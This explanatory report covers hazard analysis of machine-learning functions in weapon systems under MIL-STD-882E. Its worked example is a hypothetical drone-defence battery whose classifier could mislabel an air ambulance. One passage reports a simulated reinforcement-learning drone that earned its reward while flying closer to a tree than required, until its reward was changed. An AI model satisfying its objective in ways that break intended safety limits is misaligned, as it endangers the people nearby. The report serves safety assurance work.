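# Hazard analysis and assurance of machine-learning functions in weapon systems

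## Safety of weapons and the problem of learned software

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine could do unintended harm and removes or reduces those risks before the machine goes into use. Armed forces apply it to vehicles, ships and aircraft, and with particular care to weapons, whose crews work beside explosives. In the United States the main rulebook is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers usually call MIL-STD-882E. The standard requires engineers to list what could go wrong, rate each item, reduce the risks, check that the reductions work, and refer any remaining risk to an official with the authority to accept it. The Department amended the standard on 27 September 2023 as Change 1, and GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists that version as current.

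Modern weapons rely on software for much of what they do, and some of that software is now trained on data instead of written as rules by a programmer. Such *learned functions* can sort radar tracks or recognise objects in images where nobody has managed to write adequate rules. They fit badly into a safety procedure designed for software whose intended behaviour is specified in advance.

### Hazards, mishaps and risk

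In a truck-mounted rocket launcher, an electric current through the firing circuit ignites the rocket. If stray current can reach that circuit while a soldier is loading, the launcher has a *hazard*, which is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. The hazard exists even when nothing happens. The *mishap* is the event itself, in which the rocket ignites and kills the loader. *Causal factors* are the mechanisms that trigger the hazard, such as a chafed cable or a strong radio transmitter nearby. *Risk* combines the severity of the mishap with its probability. Distinguishing these terms helps engineers compare fixes. Replacing the cable addresses only one causal factor, whereas a switch that disconnects the circuit during loading also addresses the transmitter and probably some causes nobody had thought of.

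The Department of Defense sorts mishaps into four severity categories. Meeting any one of the criteria in a row is enough.

| Severity category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Loss in money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2, Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
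| 3, Marginal | Injury or illness costing one or more working days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4, Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

These thresholds come from the 2012 text and appear to be unchanged by the amendment. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists what Change 1 altered, and the list includes neither the severity table nor the definition of a mishap. One possible death is enough to put a mishap in category 1, the most severe category, so the loader's death and the loss of an airliner with 200 people on board get the same rating.

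The standard defines six levels of probability. Its binding part describes them mostly in words, and an appendix gives the following example figures.

| Probability level | Meaning for a single item | Example figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, Frequent | Likely to occur often in its life | 1 in 10 or more |
| B, Probable | Will occur several times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| C, Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
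| D, Remote | Unlikely, but possible | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| E, Improbable | So unlikely that one can assume it may never occur | Less than 1 in a million |
| F, Eliminated | Cannot occur, because the hazard is gone | None |

The figure for "improbable", generally less than one in a million, is the only one that also appears in the main text. Each programme chooses the unit the probability is measured against and must record its choice. The appendix allows mishaps per firing, per flight hour, per year of service or per life of an item, among others. This choice can affect the probability level more than the engineering does. Suppose that stray current ignites a rocket once in two million loadings. The mishap is improbable per loading, but a crew that loads the launcher 40 times a week for 20 years loads it about 41,600 times, so the chance of a mishap over the launcher's life is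 roughly 2 per cent. On the example figures that is "probable", three levels above "improbable".

Severity and probability together determine the risk level. A catastrophic mishap is a high risk at probability levels A to C, a serious risk if remote, and a medium risk if improbable. Medium is the lowest level it can have unless the hazard is removed. The standard does not allow a hazard to be classed as "eliminated" on the basis of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment.

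### Harm that a weapon is meant to do

A weapon that works as intended kills people and destroys things, so the Department of Defense standard defines a mishap as an event, or a series of events, resulting in *unintentional* death, injury, illness, damage or loss. By implication, though not explicitly, a rocket that destroys the enemy vehicle its crew lawfully aimed at has not caused a mishap. The definition applies regardless of who is killed. Engineers must consider effects on the public as well as on military personnel and equipment, so the unintended death of the loader, of friendly infantry or of a villager is a category 1 mishap.

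The armed services use a separate definition for reporting accidents. As the Air Force quotes it, the definition expressly covers injuries that the Department's activities cause to people outside the Department. Under a guide from the Department of the Navy (2018), accidents in a combat zone are also reportable unless they result from direct enemy action.

A hypothetical air-defence battery illustrates the harder cases. It protects a military airfield near a city against small attack drones. Its radar and cameras detect objects, and a computer joins successive detections of the same object into a *track*, a record of where the object has been and how it moves. A neural network, a kind of program whose behaviour comes from training, then classifies each track as a hostile drone, friendly aircraft, civilian aircraft, bird or other object. Tracks classified as hostile drones become targets for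 the battery's interceptor missiles. The designers must decide whether an operator, an independent check or nothing stands between the network's label and the launch. The worst mishap is firing on a friendly or civilian aircraft.

Suppose that the network labels an air ambulance as a drone and the battery shoots it down. The launcher, missile and fuze all worked, and somebody may have pressed the button on purpose. The deaths are still unintentional, because nobody meant to kill the people on board, so the event is a category 1 mishap. Now suppose that the battery destroys a real drone above a suburb, after the commander had accepted that wreckage might fall on houses, and the wreckage injures a resident. This event was planned, and the standard counts planned events as mishaps only for environmental damage. On the most natural reading, the injury therefore falls outside the definition, and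 the decision to fire is a matter for the law of war. The line is not sharp, because the injury would probably count as a mishap again if the interceptor's own wreckage had caused it by landing somewhere nobody had predicted.

Change 1 explicitly added civilian harm to the standard. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which the Department adopted in August 2022, prompted the addition. According to Hales, one action in the plan was to extend safety reviews of future weapons to features that help spare civilians, such as a way to render a munition safe, a pre-planned abort after launch, or an adjustable explosive yield. An abort would matter a good deal for the drone-defence battery, because it would allow a few more seconds to discover that the battery had fired on an air ambulance by mistake.

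The amendment itself was more modest. The foreword now mentions mitigating the risk of civilian harm, and the list of definitions includes the term. Civilian-harm requirements are now among the examples of requirements that a programme must identify, write into its specifications and pass down to its subcontractors. Hales lists no new analysis task, no change to the risk matrix and no mention in the standard of aborts or adjustable yields. The new definition covers death or injury of civilians, and damage to objects that are not military objectives, resulting from military operations during hostilities. It does not contain the word "unintentional", so the resident under the wreckage has suffered civilian harm even if no mishap has occurred. However, the risk ratings still apply to mishaps. The case of a misidentified aircraft involves both a mishap and civilian harm. *Civilian Harm Mitigation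 and Response (CHMR)*, by two Pentagon safety officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), includes support for positive identification of targets among the ways engineering can help protect civilians.

The organisation behind the new wording has since shrunk. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Department had fully implemented none of the action plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025, and that its components had ended funding for a civilian-harm data platform and lost or reassigned many of the staff. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, reported that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had nine staff by the end of that year. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August, in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, that the blowback might lead to a partial restoration. None of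 this changes the standard's wording, but a programme office that wants to know what a civilian-harm requirement for a drone-defence battery should contain now has fewer people to ask.

### Why software gets no failure probability

An engineer can estimate how often the insulation on the launcher's cable fails, because thousands of similar cables have been in service, they wear out in known ways, and a laboratory can age a few hundred more and count the failures. Paragraph 4.4 of the Department of Defense standard rejects this method for software. It states that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", because software is generally specific to one application and its reliability cannot be estimated the way hardware's can.

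The difficulty goes deeper than a shortage of records. Software does not wear out. A fault in it is present in every copy from the first day, and the software fails whenever an input arrives that triggers the fault. Let F be the set of inputs on which a function gives a dangerous output, and let p(x) be the probability that input x turns up in use. Then, for any one input:

P(failure) = the sum of p(x) over all inputs x in F

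Engineers usually know neither F nor p(x). If they knew F, they would repair the fault. The distribution p(x) depends on where and how people use the weapon, so the same program can be harmless in one theatre and deadly in another.

The standard therefore rates software by the severity of the mishap to which it could contribute and by how much control it has over the hardware, from full autonomy down to no safety impact. The combined rating determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software. It measures how much depends on the software, and the appendix on software warns against confusing it with risk. The highest hardware risk rating may rule out a design, whereas the top software rating only means that the programme must spend more on analysis and testing. Engineers consider likelihood only at the end, and less precisely, when they use the results of that work to judge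 how much the software adds to the risk of each mishap, counting missing or weak evidence as risk.

This is a defensible way to avoid needing a number that nobody can supply, but it makes the rating depend on the analysis and testing. If engineers learn little about a particular kind of software from those tasks, they learn little from the rating either.

### How a learned function is made

Building the battery's network starts with *training data*. Engineers fly drones, helicopters and light aircraft past the radar, collect recordings of airliners and birds, and store each track as a list of measurements: speed, height, rate of turn, strength of the radar echo, and the flicker that rotor blades add to the echo. People who know what was flying label each track. The collection might contain several hundred thousand examples.

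The *model* is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It multiplies the measurements by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, passes them through a simple function, and repeats this over many layers to produce one score for each class. The weights, and therefore the scores, start out random. A training program then feeds in labelled examples, calculates how far the scores are from the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of these steps, the model classifies most of the examples correctly. Programmers wrote the training program and chose the size of the network and the data, but none of them wrote the rule that separates a drone from a light aircraft. That rule is spread across perhaps millions of weights, and inspecting them individually reveals very little about it.

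Before training, the engineers set aside some labelled tracks as a *test set*. A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their accidental details, so only tracks not used in training give a fair idea of its performance. The result is usually an average, which can mislead. If a test set of 10,000 tracks contains 40 light aircraft, a network that labels all 40 as hostile drones and everything else correctly still scores 99.6 per cent.

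The share of errors on the test set is an estimate of the sum above, but only if tracks appear in the test set about as often as they do in use. The standard dropped this number, and ordinary software seldom comes with an estimate of it. Engineers call a difference between the two frequencies *distribution shift*. An air-defence battery is almost certain to meet it, because the enemy chooses what to fly and has every reason to choose something new.

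The lack of a complete written specification is a separate problem, and perhaps the more awkward one for safety engineers. A conventional classifier might include the rule that any object faster than 150 metres per second is not a small drone. A reviewer can judge whether the rule is sensible, find the code that implements it and test it at 149 and 151 metres per second. For a network, engineers can specify the inputs it should accept, the classes, the maximum error rate and the requirement to label civilian aircraft as civilian aircraft. That requirement is clear, but it does not define which combinations of speed, height and echo indicate a civilian aircraft. If engineers could write that definition in full, they would have little need to train a network. Instead, they use a finite set of training examples. The network still labels tracks that lie between or beyond those examples, and a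 reviewer has no written rule against which to check those labels.

The standard still applies to learned functions, because the Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions together with computer data, which includes a network's weights. The network in the drone-defence battery therefore goes through the same ratings and tasks as any other program, although the standard had no guidance on machine learning, according to a 2023 talk at a National Defense Industrial Association conference. Under the standard, the purpose of those tasks is to increase confidence that software "will perform as specified".

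## Carrying out the functional hazard analysis

Before engineers can decide how thoroughly to analyse and test a program, they need to know what it does and what could happen if it malfunctioned. They learn this from a *functional hazard analysis* (FHA), in which they list a system's functions, how each can fail and the consequences, and mark the functions that matter for safety. The Department of Defense added this analysis to its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, in 2012 as Task 208. A contractor must do an FHA only if the contract names it. However, nearly every safety review authority expects one, according to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide for applying the standard to software.

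The guide divides the work into nine subtasks, and analysts record the results in the columns of a worksheet. For the neural network in the drone-defence battery, one row might look like this.

| Subtask | Entry for the track classifier |
| --- | --- |
| 4.1 Break the system into parts | Fire-control computer, track classifier |
| 4.2 List every function | Assigns each track to one of five classes |
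| 4.3 State the failures and their consequences | Labels an air ambulance as a hostile drone, and the battery shoots it down |
| 4.4 Rate the severity | 1, catastrophic |
| 4.5 Mark the functions that matter for safety | Safety-critical |
| 4.6 Allocate them to subsystems and software | Software in the fire-control computer |
| 4.7 Map them to the software design | The network's weights, and the code that prepares its inputs and reads its scores |
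| 4.8 Assign the software criticality index | Depends on what stands between the label and the launch |
| 4.9 Write requirements that reduce the risk | The battery shall not launch at an object that is broadcasting a valid civil transponder code |

A transponder is a radio that broadcasts the identity of the aircraft carrying it. The entries are short, but several take more thought for a learned function than for ordinary code.

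### Listing the functions

If the design already specifies particular hardware, analysts break the system down by hardware; otherwise they break it down by function. They then need two lists of what each part does, one drawn from the specification and the other from examining what the components can do, documented or not. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities expect the second list to reveal hidden functions, especially in commercial components. Suppose the battery's radar is a commercial model with a maintenance mode that injects artificial tracks. Nobody on the programme asked for that function, but it could send the track of a nonexistent drone to the fire-control computer. The guide also recommends listing things the system must never do, each of which the design should make impossible or block.

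The network's only specified function is to classify tracks, but in use it labels everything the radar detects, including weather balloons, kites, patches of heavy rain and aircraft types that did not exist when the engineers collected the training data. Nobody specified a function for classifying weather balloons, and analysts cannot find one by reading the network's weights. They have to list the objects that could appear over the airfield and consider the consequences of each label the network could assign to them.

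In *Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, NASA researchers Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues discuss a related analysis used in civil aviation. They warn that a poor analysis can produce the wrong requirements, and that the system will then be unsafe even if engineers test it rigorously against them. They add that the list of functions often varies with the expert who draws it up. The main civil guidance gives analysts a table to fill in but little help in identifying the functions.

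### Asking how each function can fail

Analysts use a short list of prompts to avoid considering only the most obvious failure. The guide's four prompts are that the function is unavailable, malfunctions, happens out of sequence, or happens at the wrong time. Other lists also include the function operating when nobody wants it to, which an analysis of a weapon should consider explicitly. The following table combines the prompts and applies them to the command that launches an interceptor and to the classifier.

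| Prompt | Launch command | Track classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does not operate | No launch when the crew orders one | The track gets no label, or keeps an old one |
| Operates when not commanded | Launches while a soldier is loading | Labels recorded tracks, replayed for crew training, while the launcher is armed |
| Operates at the wrong time or out of sequence | Launches before the launcher has finished turning | Labels a track before the radar has measured any rotor flicker, or after the aircraft has turned away |
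| Operates wrongly | Sends the missile to the wrong coordinates | Labels an air ambulance as a hostile drone |

A wrong label is the hardest of the classifier's failures to detect while the battery is running. Suppose the network gives the air ambulance a score of 0.97 for "hostile drone" and 0.03 for all the other classes together. The label arrives on time and in the right format, and every self-test passes. A conventional fault monitor would find nothing wrong, because it looks for values that are missing, late or out of range. The high score may even reassure the crew, although it is a poor guide to the chance that the label is right unless engineers have compared such scores with what was actually flying.

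Analysts could overlook this failure by reading the standard too literally. In *Functional Hazard Analysis with Mil-Std-882E* (2025), the system safety engineer Simon Di Nucci criticises Task 208 for focusing on malfunctions. He points out that software-intensive systems have killed people while working as intended, either because the specification was wrong or because the system did something its operator did not expect. The problem is worse for a learned function, whose specification usually allows some errors. If the specification permits the network to mislabel one civilian aircraft in 1,000 and it mislabels only one in 2,000, an analyst could argue that the network was working correctly when the battery shot down the air ambulance.

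I think the standard's wording supports a better reading.

It defines a safety-critical function as one whose "failure to operate or incorrect operation" directly results in a catastrophic or critical mishap. Shooting down an air ambulance because it was mislabeled is incorrect operation in the ordinary sense. The guide likewise counts "unexpected results" as a malfunction. Analysts will recognize such malfunctions if they judge each label against what was actually flying and ignore the permitted error rate.

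Carmakers treat the problem separately. *The Safety of Autonomy* describes an automotive standard, on the "safety of the intended functionality", for showing that a system's normal behaviour is safe. The US military standard has no equivalent task, and the 2023 amendment did not add one. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was one option.

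Some failure-mode prompts written for machinery do not suit a classifier. In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) started from seven failure modes that American and German carmakers use, including "degraded function" and "exceeding function". A pump can lose pressure gradually or deliver too much, but a label is either right or wrong. For categorical outputs, they therefore dropped both modes and put every incorrect value under one heading. They also added "early function", because different teams might otherwise classify the same early output differently.

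Grouping all incorrect labels under one heading is too coarse for a weapon. The battery's network has five classes, and it can mistake each for any of the other four, which makes 20 possible errors. In four of them, it labels something else as a hostile drone, and the battery may fire at an aircraft, or at a bird above a city. In another four, it labels a hostile drone as something harmless, and the drone gets through. The other 12 confuse harmless objects with one another and do not lead to a launch.

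A drone that gets through and kills someone on the airfield may not count as a mishap, because the standard covers unintentional harm and the enemy intended this harm. A programme could reasonably treat the missed drone as a failure of performance, but it should record that choice, because missed drones are linked to mistaken attacks on aircraft. If the designers raise the score a track needs before the battery treats it as hostile, the battery will fire on fewer aircraft by mistake but let more drones through.

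### Rating the consequences

Analysts rate the severity of each consequence without considering how likely it is, and each function takes the rating of its worst consequence. A function rated catastrophic or critical is *safety-critical*, and one rated marginal or negligible is *safety-related*. The standard's term for both is *safety-significant*. Under Task 208, analysts consider the next effect of a failure as well as the final outcome, so the consequences below include both.

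| Function | Failure | Consequence | Severity category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form tracks | Joins detections of a drone to those of a helicopter crossing its path | The helicopter inherits the label "hostile drone", and the battery shoots it down | 1 |
| Classify tracks | Labels an air ambulance as a hostile drone | The air ambulance becomes a target, and the battery shoots it down | 1 |
| Launch interceptor | Launches without a command during loading | The rocket motor ignites and kills the loader | 1 |
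| Abort interceptor in flight | Ignores the abort command | The missile continues towards an aircraft that the crew has now recognised, and destroys it | 1 |
| Record tracks for later review | Stops recording | The crew loses some recordings, at a cost of less than $100,000 | 4 |

These ratings assume that nobody intervenes. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities base the criticality index on *unmitigated* severity, so shooting down an air ambulance is rated catastrophic even if an operator might notice the mistake. The operator affects the other half of the index, which measures how much control the software has.

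The helicopter in the first row also shows why analysts need to separate functions carefully. The classifier may have labelled the drone correctly before the tracker attached that label to the wrong aircraft. Campean and colleagues follow the carmakers' rule that an incorrect input is a failure of the function that supplied it, which makes the first row a tracker failure. If the tracker follows an unfamiliar aircraft accurately and the classifier mislabels it, the classifier has failed, because its input was correct.

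The recorder would probably be harmless in a conventional battery, but it could be dangerous if the programme uses its recordings to retrain the network. A recorder that attached the wrong identities to tracks could cause the next version to label light aircraft as drones. Recording may still not be a safety-critical function, because the harm would not follow directly. But the recorder would be a *safety-critical item*, the standard's term for hardware or software that could contribute to a catastrophic or critical mishap. The worksheet would therefore need a new row, even though the recorder's code had not changed.

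Severity also depends on where people use the weapon. Mbaye and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed aircraft on a disaster-response mission, where losing the aircraft is more serious over a city than over countryside. On a closed test range with no crewed aircraft and no people within reach, a wrong label from the battery's network might only waste a missile, but beside an airport it could lead to hundreds of deaths. The Department of Defense requires contractors to update the analysis after operational changes as well as design changes, so moving the battery may require an update.

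### From functions to software

In subtasks 4.6 and 4.7, analysts assign each safety-significant function to a subsystem and trace it to specific parts of the software design. This is the main difference from the civil aviation analysis, whose primary purpose is to discover hazards. The military version also has to show which software carries out each function, although the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities see no reason why one worksheet could not serve both purposes.

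The tracing shows later analysts where to start reading and whether the designers have kept the dangerous functions separate, so that the most demanding work can concentrate on a small amount of code. The launch command, for example, might lead to two modules of a few hundred lines each. The network has no such module for recognising civilian aircraft, because the same weights produce the scores for all five classes. Analysts can trace that function only to a particular version of the weights and the code around them. The whole network therefore takes the criticality of its most dangerous label, even if it mostly recognises birds.

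After assigning the criticality index, analysts check whether the design already deals with each failure. If it does, they mark the relevant requirements for later verification. If it does not, they write new ones and pass them to the engineers. The standard suggests requirements for tolerating, detecting, isolating, announcing or recovering from faults. Most of these depend on some sign that a fault has occurred, and there is no such sign when a network confidently assigns the wrong label. The requirement "The network shall not mislabel civilian aircraft" is reasonable but does not specify anything a designer can build. A requirement to check for a transponder code before launch is more useful, because the check relies on information from outside the network and engineers can test it separately.

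### The Navy's package-delivery robots

None of the nine subtasks depends on whether programmers wrote the software or trained it, but the US Navy's Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which oversees weapon safety, funded a study of whether the analysis needs to change for learned functions. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021, with Loren Edwards) describes the fictional system that the team invented for the study and calls a sandbox.

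In the scenario, two identical robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks and then walk to a single recipient. They follow satellite-navigation waypoints from a mission planner that uses machine learning. Near the destination, an image-recognition network called the "seeker" takes over the steering and looks for the recipient's side profile. The packages are hazardous, and the team defined delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic mishap. Both robots must arrive at the same moment, because the recipient will not wait and a late robot might give its package to somebody else. Another learned function controls the timing. The waypoints, seeker and simultaneous arrival would all suit a pair of guided missiles, although the paper presents the system only as delivery robots.

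The team found no gaps in how the analysis identifies a function's safety significance. Using machine learning for a function changes neither the severity of a wrong delivery nor the amount of control the software has, so the criticality index stays the same.

This conclusion is sound, but it follows from the definitions alone. The sandbox was more useful for working out what else the worksheet should contain. The team drew on real naval research to design interfaces, messages and several kinds of learning algorithm, and then had to fill in every column of the worksheet. Another advantage of an invented system is that its designers can publish it.

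The delivery-robot example cannot show that the analysis finds hazards nobody expected. The team decided at the outset that a wrong delivery was catastrophic, which guaranteed that this hazard would appear in the worksheet. It also chose to count package theft as a safety problem, partly to give the image-recognition network more to do. The robots had no accident records and no users who might behave unexpectedly, and the team was still building the software when the paper appeared. A stronger test would give several teams the same real system and later compare their worksheets with its incidents. The worksheets might differ a good deal, given the variation between experts that the NASA researchers describe.

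Devoid and Middendorf, two engineers at a safety consultancy, seem to disagree with the Navy team, but their stronger argument, about training data, is compatible with the Navy finding. In *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, they argue that ordinary software safety work will miss hazard sources in learned components, and that these sources need a specialised process. They treat a misclassification as a source of hazard in itself. One of their reasons is that learned components can give different outputs for the same input. This reason is weak in the battery's case, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same track the same label every time. Their stronger argument is that errors can come from the training data or from use outside the conditions the data covered, and software engineers may not know how to examine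 either. Analysts can establish that a wrong label would be catastrophic without knowing anything about the training data, but they need to know about the data to establish why the network might produce one.

### Deciding which functions count as learned

The Navy team wanted engineers to give learned functions extra attention, so it needed a way to recognise them. It proposed a score with two criteria:

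1. The developers built the algorithm from approximations, such as simulated data, and not from an equation that accurately represents the physics.
2. The developers built the algorithm from a sample that is smaller than the full population of cases.

A function that meets either criterion is an "AI Type". The battery's network meets the second because no collection of tracks includes every flight, past and future. It also meets the first if some of the training tracks came from a simulator.

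A regression line, the straight line that best fits a set of points, is a harder case. Nagy and Sivapragasam use one to explain the second criterion: if the plot already contained every point that could ever occur, nobody would need the line. Suppose that the battery predicts a missile's flight time with a line fitted to 200 test firings at distances of 1 to 4 kilometres:

flight time in seconds = 0.5 + 2 × distance in kilometres

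The line scores a point because the 200 firings are a sample, and arguably another because it stands in for the physics of the missile's flight. With both points, it has the same score as a network with a million weights.

Both the line and the network can be wrong outside the range of their data. At 6 kilometres the line predicts 12.5 seconds, but the missile may take longer because its motor has burned out and it is slowing down. The test firings gave no information about this slowdown. A reviewer can plot the line, see where the data end and require the program to reject any distance above 4 kilometres, but no check that simple exists for a network that combines dozens of measurements.

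Even a handwritten rule can qualify as an AI Type. If an engineer studied 300 recorded flights and decided that small drones never exceed 150 metres per second, the rule rests on a sample, and another engineer might have chosen 140. On a strict reading, much ordinary weapon software therefore qualifies, which makes the score a poor definition. It may still be a useful screening question, because the team meant it to start a discussion between safety engineers and developers, and a false alarm only adds some paperwork. Asking whether a reviewer can read and check the resulting rule would separate the regression line from the network.

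### Three extra columns

The team's first three recommendations each add a column to the worksheet. In the first new column, engineers record the score and name the algorithm. For a neural network with three or more layers, they also state whether they have enough training data and, if not, whether they considered an older, simpler method.

In the second column, developers explain whether the function needs to be learned at all or whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps after dividing the cases into groups. In the drone-defence battery, written rules could deal with objects that broadcast a valid transponder code and with objects too fast to be small drones, leaving the network only slow objects that broadcast nothing. The network would then never have to classify an air ambulance with a working transponder. However, an enemy could exploit the transponder rule by fitting a drone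 with a transponder that broadcasts a false code.

In the third column, developers justify any decision to let the function act autonomously. They explain how a person, or conventional hardware or software, could check the function's output. If no such check is possible, they document the function's expected success rate and limitations, where the training data came from, and whether an outside organisation will review the data and confirm the success rate. The team wanted to reduce the control that learned software has because it doubted that such software could pass the tasks required at the top level.

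The columns have no pass criteria, so a developer could write a paragraph in each without changing the design. They are useful mostly because of their timing. The Department of Defense wants the first version of the analysis as early as possible, when adding a transponder receiver is still cheap.

### Common errors

A reviewer can find many faults in a finished worksheet without knowing the weapon in detail. If the consequence column contains the same sentence for every failure of a function, the analyst probably copied it, because launching too early and failing to launch seldom have the same result. Entries that end with "incorrect label" or "loss of data" are incomplete. Each entry should trace the failure to injury, equipment damage or environmental harm, or explain why none of these could result.

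The reviewer can also easily spot severity ratings that depend on someone intervening, because the explanation usually includes a phrase such as "the operator would notice". The reviewer can then ask what the rating would be without the operator. For a learned function, the reviewer should also look for at least one row in which the equipment is healthy, the input is accurate and the answer is wrong. An analyst who lists only missing and late labels as failures of a classifier has analysed it as if it were ordinary electronics.

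Missing functions are harder to spot because there is no entry to question. A reviewer can choose a few components, read the manufacturers' manuals and check whether every capability appears in the worksheet. For the network, the reviewer can check the worksheet against a list of everything that flies near the airfield. Rows marked "not safety-critical" are also worth rechecking. Di Nucci complains that people often take this label to mean that a function has nothing to do with safety, when it may still be safety-related.

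A subtler mistake is to enter the network's test-set error rate as the probability of a failure. Task 208 calls for a probability as well as a severity for each failure, whereas the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities add a probability column only if the programme specifies one. An error rate of 0.4 per cent on test tracks measures how often the network mislabels a track, not how often a mishap occurs, and as an average it can hide the errors that matter most. A reviewer who finds the error rate used this way should ask what share of the civilian aircraft in the test the network labelled as hostile drones.

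## Tracing how a learned function can fail

The functional hazard analysis of the drone-defence battery identified that the network could label an air ambulance as a hostile drone. In the *subsystem hazard analysis* (SSHA), engineers look inside the subsystem for possible causes. In a conventional classifier, they might find a faulty line of code and correct it, but a network contains no such line. Most of the causes therefore lie outside it, in its data, the choices developers made before training, the equipment that supplies its inputs, and the crew's understanding of its labels.

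### Where the causes enter

*Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) divides the root causes of such failures into those that enter during development and those that arise in use. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) gives a version of Johnson's list with 31 causes and pairs each cause with 15 weapon functions, which produces at least 465 combinations to assess. The list is a good memory aid, but it doesn't show which causes are common, and giving every combination equal attention would waste most of the effort. Sorting the causes by where they enter is more practical because it shows who could fix them.

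| Point of entry | How it could make an air ambulance a "hostile drone" |
| --- | --- |
| Data collection and labels | Labellers marked several hovering helicopters as drones |
| Synthetic data | The simulator gave helicopters a cleaner rotor flicker than a real radar records |
| Training objective | The training program treated a missed drone and a mislabelled aircraft as equally bad |
| Model choice | The network fitted the few recorded ambulances so closely that it fails on another model of helicopter |
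| Corrupted interface | The tracker's message arrives without the rotor-flicker value |
| Distribution shift | A new hospital opens, and helicopters start to approach low over the airfield |
| Operator misunderstanding | The crew believes the battery is only recommending targets, when someone has set it to fire automatically |

Flaws in data collection are hard to notice because the test set usually shares them. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes studies that claimed to recognise criminals from their faces. The "criminal" pictures were often police mugshots and the others came from ordinary settings, so a model could separate the two groups by pose, clothing or background. The battery's developers would repeat this mistake if they recorded every drone at a desert range and every helicopter near a city,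 because the network might learn to recognise radar reflections from buildings. Wrong labels are a simpler problem. In a hypothetical case from Nagy and Miller, somebody labels a 1,500-metre-high navigation point as 1,500 feet, so the weapon may fly into the ground.

Developers often use simulated data where real examples are scarce. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a navy that has plenty of pictures of empty sea but very few of enemy periscopes, and cannot ensure that simulated periscopes resemble those it will meet in a war. Unrealistic background noise is a particular concern. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) describes this kind of inaccuracy as a main cause of poor performance after deployment.

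The training objective is the quantity that the training program adjusts the network to minimise or maximise. Suppose that 1,000 training tracks look alike to the battery's network, and that 600 are drones and 400 are helicopters. If every error carries a one-point penalty, labelling them all as drones gives a total of 400 points and labelling them all as helicopters gives 600, so training favours "drone". If the penalty for mislabelling a helicopter is ten points, labelling them all as drones gives 4,000 points and training favours "helicopter", which lets 600 drones through. Choosing a penalty of ten is a judgement about lives, although a developer may see it as just another setting to tune.

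*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a flawed training objective. The team trained a simulated delivery drone using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. In still air the drone flew around a tree successfully in all 20 runs, but came closer to it than the required 0.25 metres. The team changed the reward to penalise flying too close.

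The choice of model also matters, because a network can be too simple to capture real patterns or can fit its training data too closely. Kroll and Berzins cite a study in which leading models performed poorly on standard image tests rebuilt with new pictures. They also warn that a classifier with a fixed list of classes will eventually receive an input that belongs to none of them. Nagy is more optimistic and suggests that a classifier of cats and dogs would score a coffee cup too low for either label. But networks often give unfamiliar objects high scores, so the battery's "other object" class offers little protection unless the developers have designed and tested it for such objects.

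The remaining causes can appear after a network has passed every test. Nagy and Miller imagine a ship's crew downloading new training data for a weapon over a poor connection. The download is interrupted several times, the checksums that would reveal a damaged file are lost, and the crew believes the update is sound. Distribution shift can be just as hard to spot. Kroll and Berzins report that several hospital models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, became less useful over time or worked badly in other hospitals. One suggested reason was that care teams made and recorded decisions differently. Similarly, a software update to the battery's radar could cause the network to make errors even if the aircraft overhead stayed the same.

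Operators can also misunderstand a machine that is working as configured. Before the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, its crew tried to slow down without realising that the throttles of its two propellers were no longer linked. The ship turned instead, and the crew failed to recover because they were confused about which console had control. Ten people died. The ship's controls had no learned function, but a crew could just as easily lose track of whether a drone-defence battery was in automatic mode.

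Several of these causes can produce the same wrong label, so analysts need a way to tell them apart. For a mislabelled air ambulance, they could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the measurements the network received with an independent record of the flight. If they differ, the cause lies in the radar, the tracker or the messages between them.
2. Search the training data for similar tracks. If there are none, the data has a gap or conditions have changed. If there are some with wrong labels, correct the labels.
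3. If similar tracks have the right labels, retrain with a different objective or model and see whether the error disappears.

The third step gives the weakest evidence because retraining changes all the weights, so an error may disappear for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. Senczyszyn and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they can correlate conditions with failures but have a limited understanding of why a network makes a particular decision.

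### Examining one interface

The US Navy's study of package-delivery robots made three recommendations for this stage of the analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend keeping the usual hazard table but adding a "focus" column to the list of tasks to show which aspect of machine learning each task covers. They also supply questions for two of those aspects, corrupted interfaces and the make-up of the training data.

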